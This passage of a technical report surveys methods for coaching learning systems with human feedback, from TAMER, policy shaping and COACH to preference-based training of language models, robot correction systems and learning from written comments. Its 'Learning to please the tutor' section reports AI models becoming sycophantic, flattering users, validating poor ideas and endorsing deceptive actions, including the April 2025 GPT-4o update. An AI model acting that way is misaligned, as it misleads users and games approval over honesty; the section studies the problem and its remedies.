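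In a second experiment, 37 people trained one dog over eight simulated days. On the last day, 24 of them still gave feedback that added up to a positive total when the dog walked the loop.

These tutors understood what a dog would prefer. In the first experiment, 92% agreed that a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by four praises than nothing at all, which is roughly what the loop offers. They seem to have used praise to tell the dog that a step was right, not to reward it. Nearly half of them, 17 of 39, praised any step that stayed on the path, even one leading away from the house, so a dog could have kept collecting praise by walking back and forth. *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*, a later journal article by Ho, Cushman and colleagues, argues for the same interpretation at more length.

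People also reward actions that the learner hasn't taken yet. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) had 18 people teach a simulated robot, Sophie, to bake a cake by sending it positive and negative messages. The instructions described these messages as feedback, and tutors could attach them to particular objects. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded the bowl or the tray while it was still empty on the shelf. This makes sense only as a suggestion to use that object next, but a Q-learner credits the reward to the action it has just taken. In a companion paper with the same main title, Thomaz and Breazeal changed the robot to accept guidance as well as reward, and found significant improvements on several measures of learning.

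Sophie's tutors also gave mostly positive rewards, 69.8% on average. Most tutors already favored positive rewards in the first quarter of training, when the robot was doing little right. Some said they thought it would learn better from praise. Tutors may also have given up on negative messages because the robot didn't visibly react to them.

The evidence is more mixed on whether tutors give less feedback as the learner improves. In the eight-day experiment, praise for correct steps shrank from day 3 onwards, though it stayed positive. In Sophie's kitchen, tutors instead gave more and more rewards per action over the first three quarters of training, apparently because they realised the rewards were working. A designer should allow for both. If a learner counts silence as zero reward, a tutor who stops praising good work because it has become routine lowers the learner's reward for that work.

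### TAMER: predict the tutor's approval and maximise it at once

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, removed the loop by ignoring future approval altogether. Their reasoning was that a tutor who approves of a move has already thought about where it leads, so the learner has no need to add up later approval as well. Their method, TAMER, short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement", works like this:

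1. The learner describes the state and a possible action as a list of numbers, $f(s,a)$, and predicts how much the tutor would approve: $\hat H(s,a) = w \cdot f(s,a)$, where $w$ is a list of adjustable weights.
2. It takes the action with the highest prediction.
3. If the tutor sends a signal $h$, the learner corrects its prediction: $w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,[\,h - \hat H(s,a)\,]\,f(s,a)$.
4. If the tutor sends nothing, it changes nothing, because the tutor may have looked away or left.

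Suppose the learner predicted 0.2 and the tutor pressed +1. The error is 0.8. If $\alpha = 0.1$ and the only active feature equals 1, the prediction moves to 0.28. This is ordinary supervised learning, with the tutor's button presses as the labels.

People take a moment to react, so their feedback arrives after the action it judges. In Mountain Car, a standard test in which a car rocks back and forth to get up a hill, the learner acted about every 0.15 seconds. Knox and Stone assumed that each press was a response to something that happened 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier, and spread the credit evenly over that window. A step that falls wholly inside the window gets 0.15/0.4, or 37.5%, of the credit.

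The main test was Tetris. Nine people, some without any programming experience, practised twice and then each trained a learner from scratch. By the third game, the learners cleared 65.89 lines on average. The fastest-learning algorithm without a tutor cleared about 5 lines at that point and peaked at 50 after about 120 games. But a genetic algorithm reached 586,103 lines after 3,000 games. Most tutors stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could get the learner to play any better.

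In Mountain Car, learners trained by 19 people did better than a well-tuned unassisted learner for the first five attempts, and about as well after that. Those trained by the five worst tutors ended up somewhat behind the unassisted learner. On the measures from the previous section, TAMER greatly reduced the attempts needed to reach a decent level but did not improve the final level.

A learner coached this way can outperform its tutor. *Deep TAMER* (2017) replaced the simple weighted sum with a deep neural network. People used it to train learners for 15 minutes on the Atari game Bowling, and most of the learners outscored the people who had trained them.

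### Policy shaping: approval as evidence

TAMER takes each signal at face value. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, treated it as evidence from a fallible witness. Let $C$ be the probability that a given "right" or "wrong" is correct, and let $\Delta$ be the number of "rights" minus the number of "wrongs" that an action has received in a given state. The probability that this action is the right one is then

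$$P = \frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

With $C = 0.8$, a single "right" gives a probability of 0.8, two give 0.94 and three give 0.985. One "right" and one "wrong" cancel out, giving 0.5. A tutor who is correct only 55% of the time can still teach, but must give 14 more "rights" than "wrongs" to reach 0.94.

The learner also learns from the task's own rewards, and it multiplies the probabilities from the two sources. If its own experience puts the probability that left is best at 0.6 and the feedback puts it at 0.2, then left gets 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 and right gets 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. Scaled to add up to 1, these become about 0.27 for left and 0.73 for right. Because approval is never added to the rewards, the learner can't increase its total reward by walking in circles to collect approval.

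Griffith and colleagues tested this on very small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, with a program as the tutor. They scored each method over 300 games on a scale where 0 matches the unassisted learner and 1 is the most reward possible. When the feedback was constant and always correct, policy shaping scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, while adding the feedback to the reward scored 0.54 and 0.11. When the tutor gave feedback half the time and was right 80% of the time, policy shaping still led in Frogger, with 0.22 against 0.09 for the next best method. In Pac-Man, however, it scored 0.13, while a method that used feedback to bias the choice of action scored 0.25.

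Two of its assumptions favour the method, namely that the learner knows $C$ in advance and that the tutor's mistakes are random. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, a survey by Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), reports that later work validated the method with human tutors. As in the n-choice example, random mistakes do little harm. Habits that tutors share do more, and they become the central problem with language models.

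### COACH: approval relative to current behaviour

TAMER and policy shaping both assume that a given action in a given state deserves the same response whenever it happens. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) showed that people's responses also depend on whether the action improves on the learner's earlier behaviour. Participants trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. For two rounds the dog was either bad (it went straight across the green), all right (it took a safe but roundabout route) or good (it took the shortest safe route). In the third round every dog took the roundabout route. Participants rated the first step of that route on a scale from −50 to 50. The average rating was +9.8 if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been all right, and −10.8 if it had been good.

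What these tutors expressed is close to a quantity that reinforcement learning researchers call the advantage:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

$V(s)$ is what the learner can expect from state $s$ if it behaves as it usually does. Suppose there are three routes, worth 2, 5 and 8. If the learner always takes the worst route, the middle one has an advantage of 5 − 2 = +3. Once the learner always takes the best route, the middle one has an advantage of 5 − 8 = −3. The best route then has an advantage of 0, so a tutor who follows this rule stops praising the learner for taking it.

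COACH plugs the tutor's signal $f$ into a standard update, in place of the advantage:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, f\, \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s,a)}{\pi_\theta(s,a)}$$

$\pi_\theta(s,a)$ is the probability that the learner takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $\theta$ is the set of numbers that determine this probability. The fraction gives the direction of change in $\theta$ that makes the action more likely. Praise moves $\theta$ in that direction, blame moves it the opposite way, and silence doesn't change it, so a tutor can stop giving feedback without undoing what the learner has learned.

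MacGlashan and colleagues used COACH to teach a wheeled robot five behaviours, such as following a ball or going back and forth between a ball and a cylinder, each in less than two minutes. With TAMER, the robot learned only the three simpler ones and tended to forget old lessons when it got new ones. In one case, the trainer had praised the robot many times in quick succession for staying put near the ball. Later, praising it once more for staying put made it drive off. TAMER treats each signal as a number to predict, so the single signal lowered a prediction that the earlier burst had raised, whereas in COACH praise always strengthens the action.

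However, the only trainer was one of the researchers, who deliberately used the strategies COACH was built for. The experiment shows that the method can work on a real robot, but not that an ordinary owner could get the same results. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to learn from raw images in the game Minecraft.

COACH also has a mathematical flaw. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, pointed out that it ignores the discount factor, so it can settle on a plan that gives later rewards too much weight. They proved that a corrected version converges, at least to a local optimum, whether the tutor gives rewards, right-or-wrong labels or relative judgements. Nobody would then have to tell the tutor which kind of feedback to use. But the proof for right-or-wrong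 labels assumes that the ideal learner keeps receiving approvals forever. If the task stops at a goal, the ideal learner collects only a few, and the back-and-forth walker from the start of this section collects more, so the guarantee doesn't seem to cover that case.

### Which interpretation suits real tutors

*Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (Chuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tested whether, if people use praise to comment on an action, the best learner is one that interprets it that way. In an experiment with 791 people, this proved only half right. Each person trained virtual dogs to walk home along a row of four tiles. The dog started next to its door, so the tutor first had to drive it away and then teach it to come back.

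| How the dog used feedback | Share of dogs trained successfully |
|---|---|
| Q-learner, discount factor 0 | 47–51% |
| Q-learner, discount factor 0.1 | 47% |
| Q-learner, discount factor 0.45 | 35–37% |
| Q-learner, discount factor 0.9 | 22–25% |
| Total or average of the praise for each action | 26–33% |

A perfect teacher would need about 11 steps to train any of the Q-learners, but people needed over 20, when they succeeded at all. The short horizon helped a great deal, as expected from the looping example. But the dogs that kept a tally of praise for each action did badly, although they ignored the future too. This is probably because old praise continued to count in the tally. The Q-learners had a learning rate of 0.9, so each new signal almost replaced the old ones, while a dog with a tally needed enough disapproval to cancel all the earlier praise for walking away. The tally might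 do better in a task where the tutor never has to reverse a lesson. Zhang and colleagues note that these methods depend heavily on whether the tutor's actual habits match the assumed ones, so watching a few tutors can help in choosing a method.

Approval carries little information, however the learner interprets it. *CueLearner* (Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2025) compared good-or-bad scores with hints such as "more to the left" in simulated billiards and robot navigation. The learner needed about five times as many scores as hints to get the same benefit in billiards, and almost ten times as many in navigation. Simulated tutors gave both kinds of feedback in these comparisons. A tutor who can tell which way the action should change has little reason to give only a score.

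### From button presses to comparisons

TAMER, policy shaping and COACH are now mainly of interest for research and small robots. Approval is used most in training language models. There, unlike in those three methods, the tutor judges a finished attempt, and usually does so by choosing between two.

The method came out of work on games and simulated robots. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of clips in 2017, each one or two seconds long, and asked which they preferred. A model then learned a reward $R$ that would explain the choices, usually on the assumption that

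$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}}$$

and the learner practised against that model. People had to judge as little as 1% of what the learner did. Comparing is also easier than scoring when nobody could say whether one twitch of a robot's leg was good, and it doesn't depend on how generous the tutor is, since a person who likes everything still has to pick one.

OpenAI applied the same recipe to language models in InstructGPT in 2022. People ranked several answers to each prompt, a reward model learned to predict the rankings, and the language model was trained to give answers that the reward model scored highly. People preferred the answers of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Later methods such as direct preference optimisation skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly from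 the comparisons. Developers now also use AI systems as judges, and automatic checks where an answer can be proved right or wrong.

The reward model is a descendant of TAMER's $\hat H$, a learned stand-in for the tutor that keeps working after the tutor stops giving feedback. The back-and-forth loop mostly disappears because the tutor gives one verdict on the whole answer instead of one for each step, but this brings back the credit assignment problem. A person who prefers answer A may have liked its third paragraph and disliked its first, and the comparison doesn't record that. Written comments are meant to supply this missing detail.

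### Learning to please the tutor

A learner trained on approval learns whatever earns approval, which for language models includes flattery and agreement, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. A slight bias in the tutors can produce a strong one in the model. Suppose that when two answers are equally good, people pick the more flattering one 55% of the time. By the formula above, flattery then adds $\ln(0.55/0.45) \approx 0.2$ to the reward. Developers normally penalise the model for drifting from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by $e^{R/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. A model that used to flatter in 10% of its answers will do so in about 45% if $\beta$ is 0.1, and in about 86% if $\beta$ is 0.05.

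Hiring more tutors doesn't help if they all share the same bias. Policy shaping would treat a thousand approvals from tutors who favor flattery as near-certain proof that flattery is correct.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues found that, in real data, agreement with the user's stated views was one of the better predictors of which answer people preferred. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

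The best-known case came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version praised poor ideas, validated users' doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. The company wrote that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Its standard tests had looked fine, and users in a small trial had seemed to like the model. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update. The trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured whether users liked the model's responses, as the new reward did.

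Later measurements suggest the problem was not confined to one update. Cheng and colleagues reported in October 2025 that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone. In their experiments, people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became surer that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers as better and trusted it more, so a thumbs-up from them would have rewarded the behaviour that was harming them.

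The remedies that have worked add a signal that doesn't come from the person being flattered. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward during training. On OpenAI's own test, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5. In early measurements of real use, the rate of sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. This method reduces only the sycophancy that the scorer can recognise, so it would miss subtler flattery.

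A tutor working on a smaller scale can do something similar by hand. Before training starts, they can set aside some questions whose right answer is known but unwelcome, such as a request to review a business plan that contains an arithmetic error, and keep them out of training. If the learner's approval ratings rise while its answers to these questions get worse, it is learning to please the tutor rather than to do the task.

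## Coaching by instructions and corrections while the system acts

Instructions give a learner more information than approval does, but a learner can follow every instruction and finish the task without getting any better at doing it without the coach.

### Obeying and learning

Coaching by instruction has four steps:

1. Teach the learner what the instructions mean, preferably on tasks much easier than the real one.
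2. Let it practise the real task while a coach instructs or corrects it, and record what it saw and did.
3. Use the recordings to train a policy that chooses actions without instructions.
4. Test that policy with the coach absent.

The last two steps test whether the learner has learned anything. With a good coach, a learner that only does what the coach says would succeed every time in step 2, just like one that had mastered the task, but without the coach it could only guess. For the same reason, it is unclear whether the learner in the 2014 coaching experiment learned the task or only followed the coach.

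A tutor therefore needs three scores: the learner alone before coaching, the learner with the coach, and the learner alone afterwards. If these are 20%, 80% and 30%, the learner scored 60 points higher with the coach present and 10 points higher after coaching ended. Some of those 10 points may come from practice, so a second copy of the learner should practise for the same time with no coach.

Performance normally drops somewhat when the coach leaves. Suppose a task has 20 steps, the robot gets each one right 98% of the time, and any slip ruins the attempt. Alone, it succeeds $0.98^{20}$, or 67%, of the time. A coach who catches nine slips in ten cuts the failure rate to 0.2% per step, and success rises to 96%. To reach 96% alone, the robot has to slip less often or learn to recover. Recordings in which nothing goes wrong don't show how to recover, so step 2 should include the learner's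 own mistakes and the coach's responses to them.

### Advice as part of the learner

In *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners*, Maclin and Shavlik (1996) built a coach's advice into the learner, so the coach did not have to be constantly present. A person watched a program play a simulated game and could type advice at any time in a small programming language. A rule might tell the program to move east if an enemy was close by to the west. The system turned each rule into extra units in the neural network that estimated the Q-values, so the advised action scored higher whenever the rule's condition held. Q-learning then continued as usual and could strengthen, refine or overrule the advice.

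Good advice, given at any stage of training, significantly increased the learner's reward. Removing the coach took no separate step, because each rule became part of the policy as soon as the learner accepted it. But the coach had to write code, using only the terms the language provided.

### Advice distillation

*Teachable Reinforcement Learning via Advice Distillation* (Watkins, Darrell and colleagues, 2021) separated learning to take advice from learning the task. The method's three phases correspond closely to the four steps above.

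In the first phase, grounding, the learner finds out what advice means by practising simple tasks, earning reward for following the advice as well as for finishing the task. This produces a policy $q(a \mid s, \tau, c)$, which picks an action $a$ from the situation $s$, the task $\tau$ and the advice $c$. This method works for simple advice, such as which direction to head in, but is slow or fails for some more abstract advice, such as a point further along the route. In those cases, the coach steers the learner with simple advice while the system records the matching abstract advice. The learner then trains to produce the same actions from the abstract advice alone.

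In the improvement phase, the coach guides $q$ through a new task. The algorithm then drops the advice from the recordings and trains a second policy, $\pi$, to reproduce the actions:

$$\max_\theta \; \sum \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s, \tau)$$

If the coach says "left" at a junction, the first policy only has to match the word to the movement. The second policy never receives the word, so it has to infer from the maze and the target's position that it should go left.

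The evaluation phase runs $\pi$ alone. Watkins and colleagues tested it on a point moving through mazes, a simulated four-legged "ant" in similar mazes, and BabyAI, a grid world with tasks such as picking up a blue key. Programs did the coaching. The table gives success rates without a coach, averaged over three runs.

| Task | Best abstract advice | Advice at every step | Demonstrations | Rewards only |
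|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, 10×10 maze | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| Point, 13×13 maze | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Ant, 3×3 maze | 0.80 | 0.25 | not available | 0 |
| Ant, 6×6 maze | 0.56 | 0.04 | not available | 0 |
| Ant, 7×10 maze | 0 | 0 | not available | 0 |
| BabyAI, first test | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0 |
| BabyAI, second test | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.18 |

The first column shows only the best of two or three kinds of advice on each task, which makes the results look somewhat better than they should. Abstract advice still has a real advantage, since one point on the route can guide many steps.

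Watkins and colleagues compared how much teaching each method needed by counting each piece of advice, demonstrated action or reward as one unit. In the point mazes, the best advice needed an eighth as many units as demonstrations and less than a twentieth as many as rewards, even counting the units used for grounding. After four new mazes, advice had saved as many units as grounding had used. For the ant, this might take many more mazes than the three they tried.

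These ratios are a poor measure of human time, because a person has to think before choosing a point on the route, while a program can often give rewards without human effort. On the two smaller ant mazes, the ant trained on rewards alone succeeded almost every time after a million units, while the coached ant had levelled off below that. By the measures from earlier in the report, coaching reduced the attempts needed to reach a moderate level but lowered the final level.

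A small test with real people supports a narrower claim, that coaching helps most when the coach knows where the learner should go but can't perform the movements. The coaches were all Berkeley researchers, who gave advice by clicking on the screen. In BabyAI, half an hour of coaching gave slightly worse results on average than half an hour of demonstrations with the arrow keys. With the ant, whose leg movements nobody could demonstrate, half an hour of coaching did about as well as automatic rewards with 3,000 more units of supervision. Neither result is firm, with only two or three runs per condition, but the claim is plausible.

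### Taking over the controls

A coach can correct a physical robot's mistake by taking the controls for a few seconds. This would count as teleoperation in the 2014 taxonomy, but it belongs in this section because the coach is responding to the learner's own mistakes, as in DAgger.

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system that uses such corrections. A robot arm starts with a few demonstrations and then practises on real objects. A person watches and takes over when the robot struggles. The system stores the person's movements with the demonstrations and uses them as ordinary experience for reinforcement learning. Each training update draws equally on the demonstrations and the robot's experience. A separate image classifier recognises when the task is finished and supplies the reward.

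After 1 to 2.5 hours of training, the robots succeeded almost every time at most tasks, such as pushing a memory module into a circuit board. On average, they succeeded twice as often as robots trained by imitation and worked 1.8 times as fast. The person stepped in less and less as training went on.

Luo and colleagues also tested what happened without corrections. Even with 200 initial demonstrations instead of 20, success was much lower on some tasks and fell to zero for fitting a car dashboard panel. This is good evidence that the corrections mattered, since extra demonstrations couldn't replace them.

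Recap, a 2025 method from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, applies corrections to much larger models. The learner is a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written task and produces arm movements. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, first trained it on demonstrations and then let it work, sometimes with an expert ready to take over. The training signal comes from the following procedure:

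1. A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Each time step costs 1, and failure costs a large penalty.
2. A second model, the value function, learns to predict the remaining cost from the camera images. For an attempt that will succeed, this is the number of steps left, with a minus sign.
3. The system compares the prediction at each moment with the prediction 50 steps later, which is about one second of movement: $A = -50 + V_{\text{later}} - V_{\text{now}}$.
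4. If $A$ is above a threshold, the system labels the movement "positive", and otherwise "negative". The usual threshold makes about 40% of the robot's own movements positive.
5. The robot's model trains on everything, good and bad, with the label as an extra input. When it works, it always receives the label "positive".

Suppose the value function predicts 300 steps to go, and one second (50 steps) later it predicts 220. Then $A = -50 - 220 + 300 = +30$, so the robot saved 30 steps compared with the first prediction. If the second prediction is 280, $A$ is −30. This is the same advantage that COACH took from a tutor's praise, but here it is estimated from the robot's progress.

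The system always labels the expert's corrections "positive" without doing the calculation, which is reasonable only if those corrections are always good. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that the expert disrupts the robot's work by taking over, that even experts vary in quality, and that corrections can't improve subtler things such as overall speed.

| Task | Attempts without corrections | Attempts with corrections | Result after training |
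|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 300 in each of two rounds | None | Success above 90%; 50% more items per hour |
| Folding varied laundry | 450 | 287 | More than twice the items per hour; about half the failures |
| Making espresso | 414 | 429 | More than twice the drinks per hour; about half the failures |
| Assembling boxes | 600 in each of two rounds | 360 in each round | Twice the boxes per hour; about 90% success at folding and labelling |

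The baseline is the same model trained only on demonstrations. The company's announcement, Physical Intelligence's *π*0.6* (2025), also says that the espresso success rate more than doubled. But that rate ended above 90%, so failures would have had to fall more than fivefold. The paper's claim that failures fell by about half is safer to quote.

These results don't show how much of the gain came from coaching. On three of the tasks, the robot received corrections and extra practice together. On the fourth, T-shirts and shorts, it improved with practice alone, because it was already nearly as fast as the expert and corrections were hard to give. In another test, the robot learned to fold an orange T-shirt with the collar facing up and reached 97% success. The main text presents this as learning without corrections, but the appendix lists 658 corrected attempts for it, so this test doesn't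 isolate the effect of coaching either.

The coaching also took a lot of human time. If each attempt lasted the 200 seconds allowed in the espresso test, a person would need about 24 hours to supervise the 429 corrected attempts. Coaching the box robot required patience too, because its output fell after the first round of training and doubled only after the second.

### Talking a robot through a task

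Spoken coaching is easier for the coach, who no longer has to operate the robot's arms. Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Yell At Your Robot*, had people correct a robot by voice during tasks such as packing a bag, then used the corrections to fine-tune the part of the system that chose the next instruction. Physical Intelligence took a similar approach with its model π0.7, released in April 2026, for unfamiliar kitchen appliances.

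Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, trained a robot model on examples that contain both an overall task, such as "clean the kitchen", and the current step, such as "open the fridge door". While the robot works, a person or another model can supply the step. The researchers coached the robot through loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, emptying an air fryer and toasting a bagel. These tasks can take up to five minutes, and the researchers had collected no robot data for them.

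The robot first had to follow instructions that might go against its training. If a robot always does the same thing in a certain scene, its model can learn to repeat that action and ignore the instruction. Ai and colleagues tested for this by asking the robot to put rubbish in the dish bin and dishes in the rubbish, the reverse of its training data. The new model did this far better than the two earlier models, which also did very poorly on the coached kitchen tasks because they couldn't follow the coach.

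After several coached runs, the researchers used the coach's instructions to train a high-level policy that generates the next instruction based on the scene, the task and the steps so far. The first two rows below show the conditions that Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes for the air fryer, and the third shows its result for five coached tasks.

| Condition | Who chooses the next step | Result |
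|---|---|---|
| No coaching | The robot, given only "load a sweet potato into the air fryer" | Did part of the task after a few false starts, but didn't finish |
| Live coaching | A person | Much more effective |
| Trained policy | A model trained on the coach's instructions | Roughly matched live coaching |

The paper's text gives no trial counts for these comparisons, so it is hard to tell how large a gap "roughly" might cover. Ai and colleagues report success rates of generally 60–80% on unfamiliar tasks, or on familiar tasks with an unfamiliar robot, compared with over 90% on many familiar tasks.

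The trained policy works without a person, but the robot still receives an instruction for every step, unlike the final learner in advice distillation, which needs no advice. A model now gives the instructions in place of the coach, having learned which step comes next and when to move on. If the robot can't grip the basket, the model's instruction to "pull out the basket" won't help. A useful further test would compare the trained policy with a list of steps that somebody wrote in advance, to measure how much the live coaching added.

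It is also uncertain how new the task was. Physical Intelligence searched its data and found two episodes of a robot closing an air fryer, plus some footage from a public dataset, and called them quite different from the test. But The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* notes that the public footage shows an arm opening an air fryer drawer and putting a bottle inside, which is very close to loading a sweet potato. This matters when deciding which tasks to coach, because coaching may work only where the robot already has most of the necessary movements.

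A press report, BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can*, gives a more dramatic figure for the air fryer. In it, a Physical Intelligence researcher named Shi describes an early experiment that succeeded 5% of the time. After the team spent about half an hour refining how they explained the task to the model, success rose to 95%. This shows that wording can matter a great deal, but it isn't a controlled test of coaching, because the team changed the prompt until it worked and the story doesn't compare a coached robot with an uncoached one. It does suggest that, in a fair comparison, the uncoached robot should also get half an hour of work on its prompt. Otherwise, part of any gain from coaching may only make up for a badly worded request.

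A newer robot model, GEN-1.5 from the company Generalist, learns from demonstrations instead of verbal instructions. Li (2026) reports in *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展* that a person can show it a task lasting 3 to 12 seconds, and the robot then attempts the task with the objects in new positions. The learning happens in context, so the robot presumably needs the example again next time. Generalist compares this to reminding the model of something it almost knows how to do, which may also describe much spoken coaching.

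### Where coaching goes wrong

A coach can make a learner dependent by helping too much. Suppose a robot often lets a part slip, and a person always takes over and finishes the job. In the recordings, a slipping part leads to success, so the learner comes to rate that situation highly and has little reason to avoid it. For this reason, Luo and colleagues warn operators of HIL-SERL against long interventions that complete the task. It is better to get the robot out of trouble and then hand back control. Recap could have the same problem, since its value function also learns from corrected attempts.

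A drop in interventions is encouraging, but it can also mean that the coach is tired or has lowered their standards. Only a test without the coach can rule this out.

Misunderstood instructions are harder to notice, because the learner may do the right thing for the wrong reason. Watkins and colleagues give the example of a learner that hears "open the door" only when there is a door in front of it. It can learn to open any door and ignore the words. In BabyAI, about half of the policies that took abstract advice did poorly in the test environments, and the researchers had to train them further using simpler advice. The advice-taking policies' misreadings also carried over to the final policy, which copies whatever they did. Before coaching starts, a tutor can quickly check for misunderstanding by giving instructions that go against the obvious choice, as the reversed bins did for π0.7. If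 the learner opens the door after hearing "leave the door shut", more coaching on the real task will probably teach it the wrong lesson.

Corrections can also come too late. Physical Intelligence describes a robot that struggles to fit a portafilter, the handled basket that holds the coffee, into an espresso machine, perhaps because it picked the portafilter up at the wrong angle much earlier. A coach who steps in at this point shows the robot how to recover from a bad grip, but the robot may still grip it badly next time. Recap's value function can help because it may predict that the task will take longer as soon as the robot takes a bad grip, and the system then labels that movement "negative".

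Speech also adds a delay. These robots receive about 50 movement commands a second, so about 50 commands go by during a one-second warning. A spoken correction can redirect a robot that is about to open the wrong drawer, but it is too slow to save a cup that is already tipping. The coach needs to control the robot directly during fast movements.

A coach who can't react in time can give advice afterwards. Watkins and colleagues tested a variant in which the learner acts alone, and the coach then reviews the recording and adds advice at several points. The policy that can follow advice generates the action the learner should have taken at each step, and the learner trains on those actions. This did at least as well as live coaching in the mazes but worse in BabyAI. With the espresso robot, the coach could go back to the moment of the grip and correct the angle, provided that the robot can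 already follow the instruction "tilt the gripper".

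## Coaching a language model with written comments

A language model usually finishes its answer before anyone can step in, so the coach's comments come afterwards. Suppose someone asks for a short Python function that returns all the numbers from 1 to n. The model writes `list(range(1, n + 1))`, which includes n, and the person replies, "Don't include n." The reply points to one part of the answer, the "+ 1". The reply "wrong" wouldn't have shown whether the mistake was at the start of the range, at the end, or somewhere else. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to show how a comment can change a model's weights.

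### One score for a whole answer

In ordinary reinforcement learning on maths or code, a program checks the answer and returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. A widely used algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) has the model attempt the same question several times. In its simplest form, it compares each reward with the group's average:

$$A_i = r_i - \bar r$$

$A_i$ is the advantage of attempt $i$, applied equally to every token in it. If two attempts in eight pass, the average reward is 0.25, so every token in the two correct answers gets +0.75 and every token in the six wrong ones gets −0.25. A 200-token program with one faulty "+" is therefore penalized on all 200 tokens. The penalties on sound tokens eventually average out because those tokens also appear in correct answers, but this takes many attempts.

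If all eight attempts fail, the average is 0, every advantage is 0, and the model learns nothing. This is the usual outcome on hard questions. A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts fails all eight in $0.99^8$, or 92%, of groups. A comment can still help, since it can show what to change in a failed program even if no attempt has ever passed.

In work first circulated as *Provably Learning from Language Feedback*, Xu and colleagues prove that learning from comments is no harder than learning from scores, by their measure of difficulty, as long as the comments separate good hypotheses from bad ones at least as well as the scores would. In a game of guessing coin tosses, for example, "miss" rules out few hypotheses about the coin, while "miss, and the coin seems to favour tails" rules out many more. A comment that also makes the score clear meets the condition, but random text doesn't, so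 comments aren't automatically better than scores. A coach should therefore say whether the answer was acceptable as well as what to change. The condition isn't necessary, because a coach who names the best answer makes the task trivial without revealing any scores.

Language models, however, can't always work out what a comment rules out.

### Comments in the prompt

The simplest place for a comment is the conversation itself, where the model can use it at once without further training. But the comment is lost when the conversation ends, and the next person who asks for that function may get the "+ 1" again.

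Even within the conversation, the model may not act on a correct comment. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this under nearly ideal conditions. Whenever a model got a question wrong, GPT-4.1 mini commented on the mistake. GPT-4.1 mini was given the correct answer and, for some tests, a full worked solution. A filter masked the final answer if the comment revealed it. The model could try up to ten times, with all its earlier attempts and the comments on them in its prompt.

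Detailed comments helped a great deal. With them, Llama-4-Maverick scored 73.3% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. But most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds. After ten rounds, even the best models scored 15–25% below what they would have reached on the AIME if they had used every sound comment. Another model classified the remaining errors of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking. On the four tests reported, it attributed between 63% and 100% of these errors to failure to use a clear and correct comment. On multiple-choice questions, models often returned to the same one or two options after being told they were wrong.

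Jiang and colleagues investigated why models fail to correct their answers after feedback, but mostly ruled out possible causes. Models were no more likely to fail when they were confident, when the subject was familiar or when the problem needed more steps, and different models failed on different questions. Generating 25 answers and discarding any the model had already tried reduced these failures but didn't eliminate them.

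These models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones probably use comments better. It is still worth checking whether a model can fix its answer when a comment is added to the prompt, because the training methods below all depend on how the model responds to comments.

### Training on revised answers

One way to get a comment into the weights is to let the model revise its answer and then train it on the revision. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, did this with summaries of Reddit posts:

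1. The model summarises a post, and a hired annotator describes the summary's most important shortcoming.
2. A model writes five revisions with the comment in its prompt.
3. A model picks the revision that seems to follow the comment best.
4. Fine-tuning teaches the model to produce this revision from the post alone.

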